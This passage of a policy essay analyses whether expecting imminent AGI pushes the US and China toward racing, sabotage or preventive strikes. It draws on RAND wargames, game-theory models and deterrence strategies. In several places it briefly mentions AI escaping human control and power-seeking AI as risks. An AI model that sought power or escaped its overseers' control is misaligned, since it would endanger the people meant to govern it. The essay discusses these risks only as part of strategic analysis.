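All the players in these RAND exercises advise the American president, so nobody decides how China responds. Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI development, does have opposing sides. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States.

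The game's developers found that governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military action to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI." They reported growing concern about this over the years they ran the game. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable, which is close to what critics of export controls fear.

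These results fit the usual picture of a desperate country attacking the leader, rather than the leader attacking to protect its monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash thought more likely. The game is closer to evidence of escalation than RAND's committees are, because its players act against opponents instead of advising an absent president. However, its designers built it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and it assumes a race to advanced AI. A player also has less reason than a real president to doubt that the rival's technology will work, and faces no real consequences if the attack goes badly.

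### A race with invented payoffs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models how two countries decide whether to race. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the one that adopts it later receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.

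If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss of c when AGI arrives. This loss stands for dangers such as misuse, AI that escapes human control, or instability between great powers. A country whose rival keeps to the baseline gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by A − B, which is how much better first place is than second. A leader who thinks AGI will be decisive thinks A − B is very large.

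In this invented example, first place is worth 100, x is 0.3 and the shared loss is 10. The table varies only how much the countries think second place is worth.

| What the countries do | If second place is worth 40 | If second place is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 each | 80 each |
| Only one accelerates | 72 for that country, 48 for the other | 78 for that country, 62 for the other |
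| Both accelerate | 60 each | 70 each |

When second place is worth 40, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 72 instead of 70 if the rival holds back, and 60 instead of 48 if the rival accelerates too. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 60, although both could have had 70, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When second place is worth 60, a country that accelerates alone gets 78 instead of 80, so neither has a reason to start. The incentive to accelerate first disappears when the value of second place reaches 50. Because the payoffs are what governments expect, a change in their beliefs can create or remove this incentive even if the technology stays the same.

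But even in the right-hand column, a country that expects its rival to race will race too, because 70 is better than 62. It suffers the shared loss either way, so the danger no longer affects its choice. Two governments could therefore both race even if both thought that racing was terribly dangerous.

With second place worth 60, racing becomes the better choice once a country sees more than a 20 percent chance that its rival will race. If both governments thought the shared loss was 40 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 80 percent. Persuading governments that racing is dangerous therefore makes restraint much more stable, but they still need some assurance that their rival will hold back. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that cooperation depends on each country being able to verify what the other is doing.

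Imminence comes into a longer version, in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. They agree to keep to the baseline, and if one breaks the agreement, both accelerate from then on. Suppose that racing and restraint pay equally well along the way, and let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. The agreement is stable if

h(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

Believing that AGI is imminent raises h, the chance that it arrives in the round, and believing that it will be decisive raises A − B, the gap in value between first and second place, so each belief makes the other more dangerous. If second place is worth 40, the agreement fails only if AGI is more than 83 percent likely to arrive in the round. If first place is worth 300 and second place is worth nothing, the agreement fails once that chance exceeds 17 percent.

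In this version, a round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has started racing. If noticing takes a year, a government that expects AGI soon may think h is quite high. If inspectors would notice within a month, h is much lower, and the agreement can survive even among people who think AGI is close and decisive.

Expecting AGI soon can also encourage restraint. In another variant, each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives and earns something from its AI industry in the meantime. In the right-hand column of the table, restraint is worth 2 more than racing alone once AGI arrives. If racing alone earns an extra 0.5 in every round before then, mutual restraint is stable only when the chance of AGI in each round is above 20 percent. Governments therefore race for the profits if they think AGI is far off, but hold back if they think it is near and fear the danger more than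 they want the prize. *Qiushi*'s warning about AI escaping human control would push Chinese leaders toward holding back if they took it seriously.

Abraham and colleagues list many assumptions that, if changed, could alter these results. In their model, the two countries have identical payoffs and the same information, AGI is certain to arrive, and racing changes who gets it but not when. The game would change entirely if the second mover had an advantage from learning from the first country's work. The model also has no option to attack, so it can explain why two countries might race toward AGI but not why one might bomb the other's data centers.

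### Sabotage and first strikes

Root adds hostile acts to the game. In his one-round version, the United States and China would get the highest economic growth by cooperating, but sabotage is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other.

The following invented payoffs have this structure. Each country gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both commit sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Sabotage therefore pays a country more whether it expects the other to cooperate (10 rather than 8) or to commit sabotage (4 rather than 2).

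Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the contest more unstable. This is surprising for repeated play, which usually helps rivals cooperate, as it does in the model by Abraham and colleagues. But repetition helps only if a country can punish its rival later, and the victim may be unable to retaliate if sabotage weakens it for every later round or a strike knocks it out.

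In a repeated game with the invented payoffs, two countries can keep cooperating if each would answer sabotage with permanent sabotage and sees at least a one-in-three chance of another round. If a wonder weapon raises the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 10 to 30, that chance must be at least 85 percent. Someone who expects AGI soon, and expects it to end the contest, will think another round is less likely.

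The possibility of a preemptive strike affects even a country that does not want to attack. It could lose the ability to respond if it waits, and it knows that its rival has the same concern. As in Schelling's burglar problem, each government's estimate of the other's fear adds to its own.

Root's last extension adds shared dangers that build up over time, which he thinks could make cooperation possible. If any sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by another 3, perhaps because it makes each rush its work, the lone saboteur's payoff falls from 10 to 7, which is less than the 8 from cooperating. Cooperation is then stable, though a country that expects its rival to sabotage will still do the same.

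Martin and Kelly (2026) use game theory to reach a much more hopeful conclusion. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, that requires each government to think that the danger of racing outweighs the chance of coming first, and to be reasonably confident that the other will hold back. Martin and Kelly may be right about what governments ought to believe, but President Trump's talk of winning superintelligence suggests that he sees the payoffs differently.

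The models are useful for working out what follows from a belief, but they can't establish that leaders hold it, or that leaders who do would behave like the players in the model.

### What a proper test would need

The published results on rivalry with China come from very few games. According to Rich Girven of RAND, RAND had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, by the time it released the Two Moonshots results. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) reports a larger set of results, drawn from 26 games, but they concern economic disruption.

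The players also differed from typical officials. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency exercise, 33 were analysts (15 of them junior), seven were current or former principals, and ten were current or former government staff. RAND found participants largely through their work on AI or national security and through recommendations, so the players had probably thought more about AGI than most people who would advise a president. Many real decision makers might need a week just to decide whether to take the report about China seriously.

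Wargames in general have similar problems. In the War on the Rocks article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) say that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control groups and did not properly account for errors and biases. They add that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure. RAND's exercises are instead meant to find out what information, capabilities and plans a government would want in a crisis, and a handful of runs can be enough for that.

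Notes from the exercises are not enough to show that belief causes aggression, because participants already held their beliefs when they arrived. Someone who distrusts China may be quicker both to think that AGI will be decisive and to favor confrontation. Others may favor confrontation for different reasons and find the first-mover advantage a convenient argument. In either case, belief and aggression would appear together in the notes even if changing the belief would not change the recommendation.

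A better experiment would give many committees the same crisis and assign their briefings at random. Half the briefings would put AGI one year away and half 15 years away. Within each half, some would say that the first country to get AGI would keep a lasting advantage, and the others that rivals would catch up within months. Every committee would choose from the same options, including talks, export controls, covert sabotage and an air strike. The researchers would also ask participants privately what they believed, since some would ignore the briefing. If the warning is right, committees told that AGI is both near and decisive should choose force most often.

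Such an experiment would have to be large. If a belief raised the share of committees choosing sabotage or force from 20 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 160 committees, or at least 1,600 people at RAND's usual group size, to have a good chance of detecting the effect. They would need roughly 600 committees to detect an equally large extra effect from combining the two beliefs. The experiment should also include Chinese participants, or at least people who know Chinese policy well, because an American committee cannot show how Beijing would react.

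Surveys are cheaper to run than exercises. In a 2013 study, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans and Britons about attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy, partly because they found it less threatening. Researchers could replace the nuclear program with an AI project and vary how soon it would succeed and how long its advantage would last. The weakness of this method is that respondents lack a president's information and responsibility.

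League and Dawson used AI players in their own game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. Using AI players would make it easy to run the game hundreds of times, but they think nobody yet understands why AI players escalate, so we might learn more about the models than about governments from the results.

The closest experiment may be a wargame on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer described in 2023. Its 580 players were split into groups, some of which had a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some of which learned that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged them to automate the decision to use them or delegate it to junior officers. Overconfidence in their own cyber weapon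 was more dangerous, because it encouraged aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. If AGI has similar effects, a government that thinks its own AI can disarm its rival may be more likely to strike than one that fears its rival's AI.

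## Does the danger justify doubting that AGI is near?

If belief in AGI tempts governments to attack each other, that is a good reason for caution about evidence and force, but not a reason to think that AGI is far away. Some people still conclude from the danger that AGI is not near. Others conclude that officials should demand more evidence before acting on the belief, or that they may accept it but must act with restraint.

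### Why a dangerous belief can still be true

In the late 1940s, fear of a Soviet atomic bomb led some Americans to favor attacking the Soviet Union before it had one. That fear was dangerous, but the Soviets did build a bomb, almost four years earlier than the CIA's best guess. American fear of Iraq's weapons programs in 2003 was also dangerous, but the weapons did not exist. So even if belief in imminent AGI tempts leaders to use force, we can't infer from that whether the belief is true.

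Evidence should change a forecast only if its likelihood depends on whether the forecast is right. Suppose an analyst sees a 40 percent chance of AGI within five years, and then realizes that leaders who expect AGI will want to sabotage their rivals. Those leaders would want to do so whether or not AGI was coming, so the analyst should still say 40 percent.

The danger justifies only slight doubt that AGI is near. A war could delay AGI by destroying data centers or Taiwan's chip factories, so anyone who expects a war should expect AGI somewhat later. If a forecaster gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving within five years, a 5 percent chance of a war that would certainly delay it past then lowers the estimate to 38 percent.

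In the simplified model of preventive war, q is the chance that the rival gains power and c is the damage from fighting. A more destructive war has a higher c, which already makes attacking less attractive. Someone who also lowers q because war would be terrible counts the same harm twice.

Lowering q would also distort every other decision that depends on it. Suppose the honest estimate is 60 percent, but advisers say 20 percent to keep the president from attacking. The president would not have attacked at 60 percent, because the model's threshold for attacking was 87.5 percent. But at 20 percent, the president might cancel safety research that was worth funding at any estimate above 30 percent.

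Lindsay's reasons for putting the chances of AGI by 2041 near zero are philosophical, and they don't rest on the danger either. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn." Lindsay thinks machines can observe, predict and fire, but that people will still have to supply the goals and values that guide a war.

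He may be right about that even if AGI is near. An AI that designs weapons and breaks into networks can frighten a rival even if it has no goals of its own, because the government that owns it can supply them.

Lindsay also points out that AI companies and defense contractors profit from talk of AGI. If a company would announce that AGI was near whether or not it was, its announcement is not evidence either way, though it could still be true. Some recent alarm is also hard to explain as salesmanship. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and accused it and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade.

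Disbelief can be dangerous too. Lindsay himself worries that a rapid retreat from AI could set off a financial crisis that does more harm to global security than any intelligence explosion. If a belief's bad effects were evidence that it is false, this risk would be evidence against skepticism.

### The skeptics' best case

Skeptics have a stronger case when they ask officials not to act on the belief until they have better evidence. The belief is unusually hard to test. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) says that AGI lacks a clear definition and should not guide policy. Forecasters can also keep moving the date. If they predict AGI within three years and it does not come, they can predict it within another three, and each time officials will hear that they have almost no time left to act.

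Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, compares alarm about AGI with the red scares and the domino theory, the Cold War belief that if one country became communist, its neighbors would follow. The United States could test the domino theory only by letting South Vietnam fall, which it fought a long war to prevent. South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia all came under communist rule in 1975, but Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not, so the theory was partly right, but much less so than the case for the war required.

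Officials can make beliefs about AGI easier to test by asking about particular abilities. Participants in a discussion organized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that definitions based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They wanted to know whether systems could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or change military outcomes. A government can look for these abilities without first defining AGI.

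Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe one such test in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The researchers think AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on long, messy ones are growing further apart. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which matters because a result from a few months ago may already be out of date.

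High stakes can also make weak evidence look sufficient. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, which draws on Graham Webster's interviews with people who served in the Biden administration, reports that some key officials believed AGI or a self-improving system might be close. The administration bet that holding China back was worth the lost exports and the damage to relations.

A 1 percent chance of losing something worth 10,000 counts for as much as the certain loss of 100. Someone who thinks AGI will decide the whole future can therefore justify almost any policy with a tiny probability. But the same reasoning also supports the opposite policy, because a strike might start a nuclear war and a race might produce an AI nobody could control, and those losses would be enormous too. A leader still needs to know which disaster is more likely, so high stakes make good evidence more important.

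Lindsay has a related complaint about Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and others. Lindsay finds predictions in it that AI will bring both order and instability, and both precise weapons and unreliable intelligence. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and he thinks a contradictory story about AGI can likewise justify anything.

These claims don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could make weapons more precise and also make spies easier to deceive. But Lindsay is right that this story is dangerously flexible. An official could cite precise weapons as a reason to expect a strike to work, and unreliable intelligence as a reason not to wait for more information.

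The skeptics' best argument is that leaders should demand more proof for acts they can't undo. Let W be the harm an action does if the belief behind it is wrong, and B the net benefit if the belief is right. The action is worthwhile when the chance that the belief is right exceeds

W / (W + B).

The numbers below are invented.

| Action | Harm if the belief is wrong (W) | Net benefit if it is right (B) | Confidence needed |
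|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Tighter export controls | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| A missile strike on data centers | 400 | 20 | 95% |

An official who is 40 percent confident that AGI is near can justify making plans, and perhaps restricting chips, but is nowhere near justifying a strike. In a December commentary, CNAS (2025) urged humility about proposals ranging from an AGI Manhattan Project to military preemption, because no one knows whether AGI is possible. Humility is a strong reason not to preempt but hardly a reason not to plan. Similarly, several participants in the discussion described by the Federation of American Scientists thought the case for early precautions grew stronger as forecast timelines shortened, even though the forecasts disagreed.

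Demanding strong evidence protects against wars over false alarms, but it does not prevent every unnecessary war. A government that waits for strong proof may still strike once it has it, as in the simplified model, so leaders also need a reason to hold back when the alarm is true.

### Why taking AGI seriously might support restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence are also the best reasons not to race. It grants the assumptions of those who advocate an American race, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it.

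Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war, and think that none of them helps much:

- Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide how close it was. But rivals could watch its electricity use, supply chains and researchers.
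- Its rivals might think they could win. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

Better security keeps China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it also gives China more reason to attack.

Even without a war, American developers would have to keep control of their AI. A superintelligence could probably overpower every other country's forces and AI systems only if it improved very suddenly, which would leave developers little time to work out how to control it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as foreigners, so a race meant to protect democracy could end it. If the United States had an 80 percent chance of avoiding each of these dangers (war, loss of control and the concentration of power), it would have only about an even chance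 of avoiding all three.

Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Their example, with the payoffs arranged to fit that definition, gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to 50 percent.

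How much reassurance countries need depends on how attractive winning looks. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this reassurance even if the two governments never trust each other.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* raises the strong objection that a country will race even if a catastrophe is likely, if it believes that coming second means losing its sovereignty. It will do so because only the winner would gain supremacy, while everyone would share the risk of extinction.

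An example from Katzke and Futerman helps show when this is true. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider as bad as losing control. They will build it because the risk is lower. But if racing also brings a 15 percent chance of a disastrous war, the total chance of disaster from building it rises to 23.5 percent, and holding back is safer. If they are sure that China will build superintelligence anyway, they will race despite both risks. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether American restraint would make Chinese restraint more likely.

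Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies better to the country that is ahead. A country that is behind and accepts the same assumptions has some reason to attack, and Katzke and Futerman think it might prefer a limited cyber or conventional strike to permanent insecurity. If the leader holds back in a way its rival can verify, the rival loses that reason.

People who expect AGI soon do sometimes favor restraint. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, participants who stressed safety risks wanted an entente with China. Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the heads of rival AI companies called for restraint in September 2026. But Martin thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, so they may still race even if they all expect AGI soon and want to slow down.

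### When skeptics change their minds

Officials who dismiss AGI may stop dismissing it. Zweibelson (2026) writes in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that, until recently, strategists and military experts could laugh off AI futurists. Martin describes how a series of incidents and warnings pushed the risk of self-improving AI into the center of public debate. Coxon's resignation post alone had 170 million views.

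Officials who became convinced that AGI was near only during a standoff over Taiwan would depend on whoever happened to be advising them. Officials who had taken AGI seriously for years would already have argued about false alarms and hidden data centers.

This is a good reason to think about AGI early, but it doesn't prove early belief is safer, because early believers have more years to act rashly. Suppose belief brings a 1 percent chance of an attack each year, or about 6 percent over six years. If doubters have a 30 percent chance of coming to believe during a crisis, and a 10 percent chance of attacking if they do, their total risk is only 3 percent. In this invented example, early belief is safer only if preparation cuts the yearly risk below half a percent.

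The alarm of September 2026 is mildly reassuring, because it led to calls for a slowdown rather than threats against China. But the warnings were mainly about losing control of AI, and there was no military crisis at the time. News that a Chinese model had suddenly pulled ahead might have had a very different effect.

### Should anyone tell the leaders?

In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes the dilemma of whether to tell policymakers how powerful AI could become. He grants that most people would immediately want to tell them. But after reading the RAND study of preventive attack, he doubts that this settles the question, because the leaders most convinced of AI's potential power may be the most likely to attack.

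Clark suggests that future conflict over AI depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled," or convinced that AGI will transform the world. Being AGI-pilled combines several beliefs that an adviser could discuss separately. For example, the adviser could tell a president that AI may soon do most research without adding that the first country to reach that point will rule the world. The adviser can also explain that an attack might fail or start a nuclear war, because leaders are more dangerous if they hear only about AI's power and not about the limits of force.

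Keeping quiet would probably not work anyway. Sam Altman told Donald Trump shortly before his second inauguration that AGI would arrive within his term, as Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. If cautious researchers say nothing, leaders will learn about AGI mainly from people who want contracts or looser rules. Clark has a commercial interest too, but he seems to lean toward openness. In the same issue of his newsletter, he reviews a book warning that superintelligence would kill everyone and writes that people should say what they think.

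Smith wants to go further and make both skeptics and China "properly scared." He wants them to fear that AI could destroy humanity, not that America will win, so this fear could lead China to limit its own AI.

But fear of losing control could also lead to force. If Chinese leaders thought an American company was about to lose control of a superintelligence, they might attack the company even if they did not fear American domination. Frightening China is therefore safer if the United States can also show that it is limiting its own companies.

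Rendall and colleagues see a similar trade-off, in which leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may be less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Suppose complacency lowers the chance of war from 3 to 1 percent but raises the chance of losing control from 5 to 8 percent. If the two disasters are equally bad and never happen together, complacency raises the total risk from 8 to 9 percent. Slightly different numbers would reverse the result.

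But belief in AGI doesn't necessarily make governments more careful about keeping control of their AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who use the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" to suggest that officials who can't bear to lose to a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. A government that believes in AGI and races toward it could therefore face a greater danger of both preventive action and loss of control than a complacent one.

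Governments could also become complacent again after AGI arrives, if developers seem to have made AI pursue the goals they intended. Rendall and colleagues think governments have already relaxed too soon about nuclear weapons, by treating the absence of nuclear war so far as a sign that deterrence will work forever.

### Expecting AGI without expecting dominance

Officials who want to avoid a war over AGI can accept forecasts that it is near and still doubt that the first country to get it would dominate the others. By late 2026 this position is much easier to defend than denying that AGI is near. AI has visibly made rapid progress, but nobody has shown that a lead in AI would let a country disarm a nuclear rival.

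The CNAS report on AGI and the superpowers says that to gain power from AGI, a country would first have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a reasonable price. It considers five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. Loss of control would weaken the country that had AGI, and political upheaval at home could too.

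Doubts about dominance don't remove all interest in force, since the same report recommends the exercise on intervening against China. An official may think dominance unlikely and still want a plan in case it happens.

Kapoor and colleagues apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They find the opposing view, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, among both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics.

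Fearon points out that armed forces face comparable delays. A frightened government could shorten them, however, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb in about three years. Software for a cyberattack might not need a factory. The argument about delays is therefore more reassuring about a disarming nuclear strike than about cyberattacks.

For Katzke and Futerman, too, how soon superintelligence arrives doesn't settle whether it would be decisive. In their view, it would be decisive only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military power and also undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other countries could build their own systems and stay roughly level. Someone who doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence can therefore deny that any country would gain a decisive advantage, even if AGI arrives next year. A RAND report likewise leaves open when an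 early lead in AGI would become lasting economic dominance and when it would bring only temporary gains.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby even suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might be stabilizing. He notes that the United States dropped atomic bombs only while it had a monopoly on them. This is weak evidence, since it is a single case and the United States was already at war with Japan. But it fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a country with a monopoly on AGI is the one more likely to attack.

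Suppose, in the simplified model, that Chinese leaders are 90 percent sure the United States will soon have AGI, but see only a 20 percent chance that it would then dominate them. Their q is 18 percent, far below the 87.5 percent needed for war but still above the 12.5 percent at which sabotage becomes worthwhile. If each cyberattack has a 1 percent chance of starting a war, however, the threshold for sabotage rises to about 37 percent, and they have no reason to try it. In this example, doubting dominance is enough to prevent war, but it prevents sabotage only if leaders also worry about escalation.

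### The harm from each mistake

Governments have to act before they know whether AGI is near, so they should compare the harm of wrongly believing it is near with the harm of wrongly doubting it. A government that shows restraint loses little more than what it spent on preparations if AGI turns out to be far away, but it could lose a great deal if AGI is near and decisive and its rival does not hold back. It can reduce that danger by making its restraint depend on what its rival does.

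| Case | Likely harm | If the government believes AGI is near and acts with restraint |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near, and the government believes it | A race with less care for safety, sabotage, and possibly war | War and loss of control become less likely, but a rival that keeps racing may get ahead |
| AGI is near, and the government does not believe it | Little preparation for losing control of AI, and possible panic if officials change their minds in a crisis | It has time to prepare and negotiate before a crisis |
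| AGI is not near, but the government believes it is | Wasted money, needless hostility, and possibly a war over a threat that does not exist | It wastes some money on precautions but avoids the war |
| AGI is not near, and the government does not believe it is | Little harm from beliefs about AGI, though ordinary rivalry continues | It pays for some precautions that it does not yet need |

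## What can a government that expects AGI soon do without provoking an attack?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a race to AGI leads to an attack only if two things happen. Leaders must first become interested in using force, perhaps because they feel insecure or think nobody can stop them. They must then decide that attacking is better than not attacking. Mueller concentrates on this decision because a government that cannot make its rival feel safe may still be able to make an attack look unwise.

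He separates strategic reality from what leaders believe about it. Deterrence depends less on how quickly AGI is coming and what it will do than on what leaders expect. Strong defenses around a data center won't deter a rival that thinks it has found a way past them, and a sincere promise won't reassure a rival that thinks it is a trick.

Mueller therefore recommends that the leading country avoid overselling AGI's military potential when its rival is already nervous. He doubts that the American government could do much to calm expectations, because companies looking for investors have more influence on them and a strong reason to raise them. President Trump has not tried to calm them, and talks of winning superintelligence.

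Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack: make it likely to fail, make it too costly, or make it unnecessary.

### Making an attack fail

Mueller lists possible targets for an attacker, including laboratories, chip factories, power lines, data centers, the models themselves, and people from researchers to investors. These targets need different kinds of protection. A data center may need air defenses, while a researcher may need protection from assassins or bribes.

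Hardening makes a site more resistant to damage. Dispersal spreads the work across more sites, and redundancy provides spare capacity, possibly in allied countries, so that losing one site does not stop the program. Suppose an attack has a 60 percent chance of disabling a site. If a company could finish training its model at any of three sites, an attacker who struck all three would have only a 22 percent chance of stopping the training. But each site would have to be big enough to finish the training alone, which is very expensive. If all three used the same faulty cooling software, a single cyberattack might disable them together, and the attacker's chance would return to 60 percent.

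A government pays for most of this protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Tighter security also slows researchers down. The more valuable a company thinks it is to reach AGI first, the more it will resent the delay, even though the same belief makes protection urgent. Mueller expects American companies to resist such sacrifices unless someone convinces them of the need.

Protection also deters missile strikes better than cyberattacks, which may be cheap enough to try even when they will almost certainly fail.

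Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout, published in April 2026, is a national strategy built around surviving attacks. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and still respond. The strategy draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War rivalry. It aims to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

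The strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacks would disrupt its progress less. It would also develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities, which could change quickly and tempt the rival to use them.

AGI Rideout does not try to win the race, because Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is a serious danger to the United States, especially when each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It does not try to slow the race either, so a government can start without China's agreement. The government also doesn't need to know when AGI will arrive, because measures such as backup power for data centers are useful whether it comes in 2028 or 2040.

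The plan to counter a rival's new weapons addresses the commitment problem most directly, because a country that could survive its rival's AGI would not need to trust its rival's promises. In the simplified model of preventive war, a state that was 90 percent sure of losing 0.4 of its share of the future expected to lose 3.6 by waiting, just enough to justify an attack. If better defenses halved the share it could lose, its expected loss would fall to 1.8, and it would wait.

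American defenses reassure American leaders, but Chinese leaders would feel safer only if China could also survive an attack. A government that took this reasoning seriously would be fairly relaxed about China dispersing its data centers and protecting its nuclear forces.

An AI program that nobody can sabotage may also frighten rivals more than a vulnerable one, because it removes the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on to preserve a balance of power. Defenses against AI-enabled weapons could alarm rivals even more, because a country planning a first strike would also want protection from retaliation.

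Mueller replies that most measures for protecting AI add little to a country's ability to attack, and that many forms of resilience threaten nobody. He also thinks the United States would find it hard to make itself vulnerable on purpose, because its AI industry is large, has a lot of spare capacity and belongs to many private companies. Even if all those companies agreed to be vulnerable, this would reassure China only if Chinese leaders thought they could do enough damage to restrain the United States.

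This is a good answer when the protection consists of spare transformers, backup copies and software that detects intruders. It is less convincing for a secret training center inside a mountain, because Chinese leaders would fear the AI trained there even though the site itself could not attack anyone. A government that wanted to be safe without causing alarm would do better to spread ordinary computing across many visible sites than to bury its most advanced project.

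Mueller's first approach also includes attacking the rival's weapons before it can use them. He warns that this could set off a major war. It would also confirm the rival's fears.

### Making an attack costly

The United States and China both already have armed forces that can do enormous damage, so threatening to retaliate may be cheaper than protecting every data center. But the threat has to be believable. A defender can punish an invading army on the battlefield, but a government that attacks AI projects with missiles, hackers or agents puts very few of its own people at risk. The victim therefore has to threaten something else that the attacker values.

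The threat of retaliation should deter open strikes fairly well. Few countries could bomb American data centers, and American sensors would show where the missiles came from. Crippling the whole industry would also require so much damage that a threat of severe retaliation would be easy to believe. Mueller notes that nuclear threats work even when people doubt them, because even a small chance of catastrophe makes leaders careful.

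Covert attacks are much harder to deter because an attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment. Even a victim that identifies the attacker may hesitate to start a larger conflict over a few thousand ruined chips.

Suppose that sabotage is worth 3 to the attacker and that the victim threatens to retaliate with harm worth 10. If the victim is certain to identify the attacker and retaliate, the sabotage isn't worthwhile. If the victim identifies the attacker 40 percent of the time and retaliates in half of those cases, the expected punishment is only 2, and the sabotage goes ahead. Raising the chance of identification to 80 percent doubles the expected punishment to 4, which exceeds the value of the sabotage and so deters it.

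Mueller therefore favors better attribution under any strategy. It threatens no one, and it makes a government less likely to blame a rival for an accident. But a government should not make its threats more credible by accepting weaker evidence. In the hypothetical crisis over the failed cooling system, American officials who already suspected China put the chance of sabotage at 46 percent. If they had promised to retaliate whenever sabotage seemed fairly likely, retaliation would more likely than not have punished China for something it had not done.

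A government can also announce exactly what it will punish. This makes the threat clearer, but the rival learns how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike committing to a fixed response, and Mueller points out that American and Russian leaders have both failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

A government can also make retaliation more believable by putting data centers near cities, where an attack would kill more people and make escalation more likely. Supporters of MAIM want data centers kept away from cities so that attacks stay limited. A government has to decide whether deterring an attack matters more than limiting the harm if one happens.

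Threatening retaliation does not remove a rival's reason to attack. A rival that expects to lose its independence if it waits will weigh the punishment against that loss. The forces needed to punish it could also attack it first, so building more of them can make it more afraid.

### Making an attack unnecessary

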